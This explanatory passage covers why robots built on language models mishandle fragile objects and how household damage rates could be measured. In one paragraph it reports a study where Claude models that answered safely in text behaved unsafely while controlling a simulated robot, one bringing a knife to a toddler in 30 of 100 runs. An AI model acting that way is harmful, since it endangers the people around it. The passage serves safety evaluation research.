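A language model can usually identify an egg as needing more care than a walnut, but many VLAs built on such models grip both the same way. Robot training may erase part of this knowledge, but the gripper labels are a simpler explanation for much of the failure. A robot trained only on "open" and "close" labels can't use information about an egg's fragility to choose a gripper position in between.

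Other designs let robots use that knowledge to set their grip force. DeliGrasp passes a language model's estimates to a separate force controller, and Tactile-VLA outputs a target force itself. The potato result suggests that better labels can help even without a new design. However, the labels for the cups show that a robot can't act on a distinction that its training data leaves out.

The gap can also arise before the robot chooses a grip. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research program run by Anthropic, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When they had to control a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a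 toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

That example concerns harm to a child, not damage to an object, and the researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The result still matters for fragile objects. A model that answers correctly when somebody writes "there is an heirloom vase in front of the box" has been given the most important fact, whereas a robot has to notice the vase and work out that it might be an heirloom while planning how to reach the box.

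Written tests are a poor substitute for watching what the robot does. A tester could describe a vase to a model in text and ask how to handle it, then have the model control a robot in a simulated room containing the same vase. If the model answered correctly but the robot broke the vase, the recordings could show whether it overlooked the vase, misjudged it or gripped it badly. Each problem needs a different solution, and an overall rate of tasks completed without damage doesn't distinguish them.

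### Evidence from homes

There seem to be no published figures for how often household robots break the things they handle. In the real-robot trials, researchers arranged the conditions and chose a few objects. A home contains more kinds of object, and people and pets move them around.

Measuring a robot's damage rate would require counting everything it handled as well as everything it damaged. If a robot moves 50 objects a day and damages one in a thousand, it will damage something about every 20 days. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 handlings without any damage, or 60 days of work at that pace. The test would also have to include enough fragile objects, because moving a plastic cup safely 3,000 times provides little evidence about how the robot would handle porcelain.

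Owners' reports alone would miss some of the less obvious damage. An owner may find a cracked glaze months later and not connect it with the robot. Owners may also keep their most precious belongings out of the robot's reach, which would make it look safer with such things than it is. A manufacturer could reduce these problems by photographing objects before and after the robot moves them and by asking owners what they keep away from it. Both measures would require families to share more information about their homes.
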